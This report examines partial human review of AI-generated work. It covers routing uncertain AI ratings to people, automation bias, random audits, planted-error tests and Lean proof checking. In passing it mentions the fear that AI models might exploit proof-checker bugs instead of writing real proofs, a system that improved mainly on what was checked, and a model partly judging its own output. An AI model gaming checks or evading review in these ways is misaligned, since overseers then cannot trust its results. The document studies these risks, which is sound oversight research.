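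Shi and colleagues tried a similar method with a Gemini model and found that splitting a task doesn't guarantee that people do any of it themselves. On questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so people mostly checked its answers. Across all tasks, on the questions Gemini got wrong, committees were right 36% of the time when they worked alone but only 22% of the time when they used this method. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, because they more often agreed with Gemini when it was right.

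As with the scenarios in requirements inspection, much depends on who writes the list of parts. A list made from an AI-drafted visit note would miss anything the note left out, so a list made from the recording would be safer.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined human and AI ratings by asking people to check only the cases where an AI rater was unsure. The AI rater searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common rating.

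| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to people | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences (71% against 60%), even though they were less accurate overall. Showing raters evidence may have helped less than the table suggests, because practice may explain part of the rise to 91.3%. In a later round, raters with more practice and no assistance brought the combination to 90.3%, and showing them evidence no longer helped.

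People rated only the sentences the AI was uncertain about, so they didn't see its confident mistakes. Based on the published figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people didn't rate. These made up about three quarters of the errors remaining in the best combination, and better human ratings of the uncertain sentences could not have removed any of them.

Other attempts to combine people and AI have gained less. In Xu and colleagues' study, the combination scored only 0.4 points more than the AI alone, because the AI's confidence poorly predicted its errors. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best routing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from 65% to 78% when people were paired with Claude Sonnet, so a gain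 is possible but hard to achieve.

Showing people the AI's suggestions can also reduce that potential benefit. Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without showing its confidence. Committees were then right on 21% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 37% without the suggestions. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, but the drop was large. It resembles the automation bias found in other kinds of review.

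### Tying claims to their sources

Showing people the sources for a claim without the AI's verdict can reduce this bias. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of displaying the AI rater's work on the uncertain sentences against giving people no assistance. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved people's accuracy.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
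|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When people also saw the AI's reasoning and judgements, they did better on the sentences it had rated correctly (84% to 86%) but significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had rated incorrectly. In another version, they saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, as in a very short debate. The arguments neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored them.

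Reviewers should be able to use source links to catch claims that the sources don't support, but not to catch omissions, as with visit notes. A genuine quotation can also mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that the quotations matched the web pages word for word, but they warned raters that the evidence might be insufficient or irrelevant.

### Full checks of a random sample

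To find errors that everyone has overlooked, someone has to check work that nobody has flagged. A random audit does this by having an expert with the complete reference check every aspect of a random sample. If the DeepMind researchers had audited 100 random sentences that the AI was confident about, they would have expected to find about eight errors.

An audit estimates how common errors that got past review are, but corrects only those in the sample. If an auditor finds no serious errors in n randomly chosen documents, the 95% upper limit on the share of all documents with such an error is about 3/n. For example, finding none in 300 visit notes would suggest a rate below about 1%, but if the hospital produced 100,000 notes, as many as 1,000 could still contain a serious error.

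Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, used random audits to test two AI judges that decided whether mathematical statements kept their meaning when translated into computer code. A human expert checked 70 randomly chosen translations that both judges had accepted and found three wrong, which puts the error rate among accepted translations between about 1.5% and 12%. The two judges almost always agreed, but Zhang and colleagues don't treat that as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

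An audit also misses any errors its auditors overlook. In another sample that Zhang and colleagues audited, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of the translations. When auditors disagree this often, the confidence interval around a single auditor's estimate understates the uncertainty.

It isn't clear how much AI developers use designs like these. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks every pull request within the company, seems to be at least a partial exception.

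### Planted errors as a running test

An organisation can plant known errors in ordinary work and count how many its reviewers catch. This shows which types of error reviewers miss and, unlike an audit, doesn't need an expert to find the errors first. Someone has to remove the planted errors before anybody relies on the work, which matters particularly for medical records.

The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors of one type and find N real errors of that type, the draft probably contained about N/c real ones, and reviewers missed about N(1 − c)/c of them. For example, if reviewers catch 40% of planted omissions and find 30 real ones, the estimate is 75 real omissions, 45 of them missed. But if real omissions are harder to notice than planted ones and reviewers catch only 20% of them, they missed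 120.

Litvak considered a similar calculation for research papers and concluded that it probably won't work yet, because nobody can estimate how many errors there are of a type that no reviewer ever catches. The type of planted error also matters. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the natural bugs used to test CriticGPT. But a first reviewer had already caught all of those natural bugs, so they may have been easier to spot than the natural bugs that escape review.

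Organisations should also check whether reviewers act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two. Yet they revised their own rating only 21% of the time after seeing a wrong AI rating, hardly more often than after seeing a correct one (17%).

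### Computer-checked mathematics

Partial human review works best in mathematics, where software can check the part that people don't read. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem's statement and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows. People then need to check only that the statement, and the definitions it uses, mean what they should.

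On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The certification rests on four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib.
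- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof.

Using several checkers helps only if they don't share a bug, and Lean's developers have designed for this. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* seeing no AI agent attempt this unless asked to. Breitner supervised AI models as they built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a mistake. A second version therefore runs in another language, Rust, which is very unlikely to have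 the same bug.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean will still compile the false statement, but it won't compile any proof of it.

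A misstatement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum. The correct version requires one point whose value is at least as high as every other. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" produces a statement that requires only that, for each point, some point has a value at least as high, which is trivially true because each point can be compared with itself.

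Formal mathematics can also contain omissions. About 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code that proves some result. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might assume so. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes files that compile although they contain half a statement or no theorem.

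Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI translations of university-level mathematics go wrong in this way. A system built on GPT-5.2 produced statements that compiled for 87% of 227 theorems. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 24% of the 227 compiled but had the wrong meaning. With feedback from Lean, the system produced more statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the check on meaning. As with training on partial reviews, the system improved most on what was checked, which here was whether the code compiled.

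Newer models do far better. GPT-5.2, one of the two AI judges, rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A later review classified only four of those 54 as real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work.

Humans can still have a lot to check. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. If a definition were too broad, a weaker theorem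 might still pass.

Programmers can use the same approach when they can write a formal specification of exactly what a program should do. A proof could then show that the code always rounds prices down, for example, so nobody would have to read the code to check the rounding. Someone would still have to compare the specification with the customer's request, because an AI system that misreads the request can get the specification wrong, as it can with the tests. Translations and visit notes rarely have a specification this exact, so a proof checker can't yet compare them with the original text or the visit.
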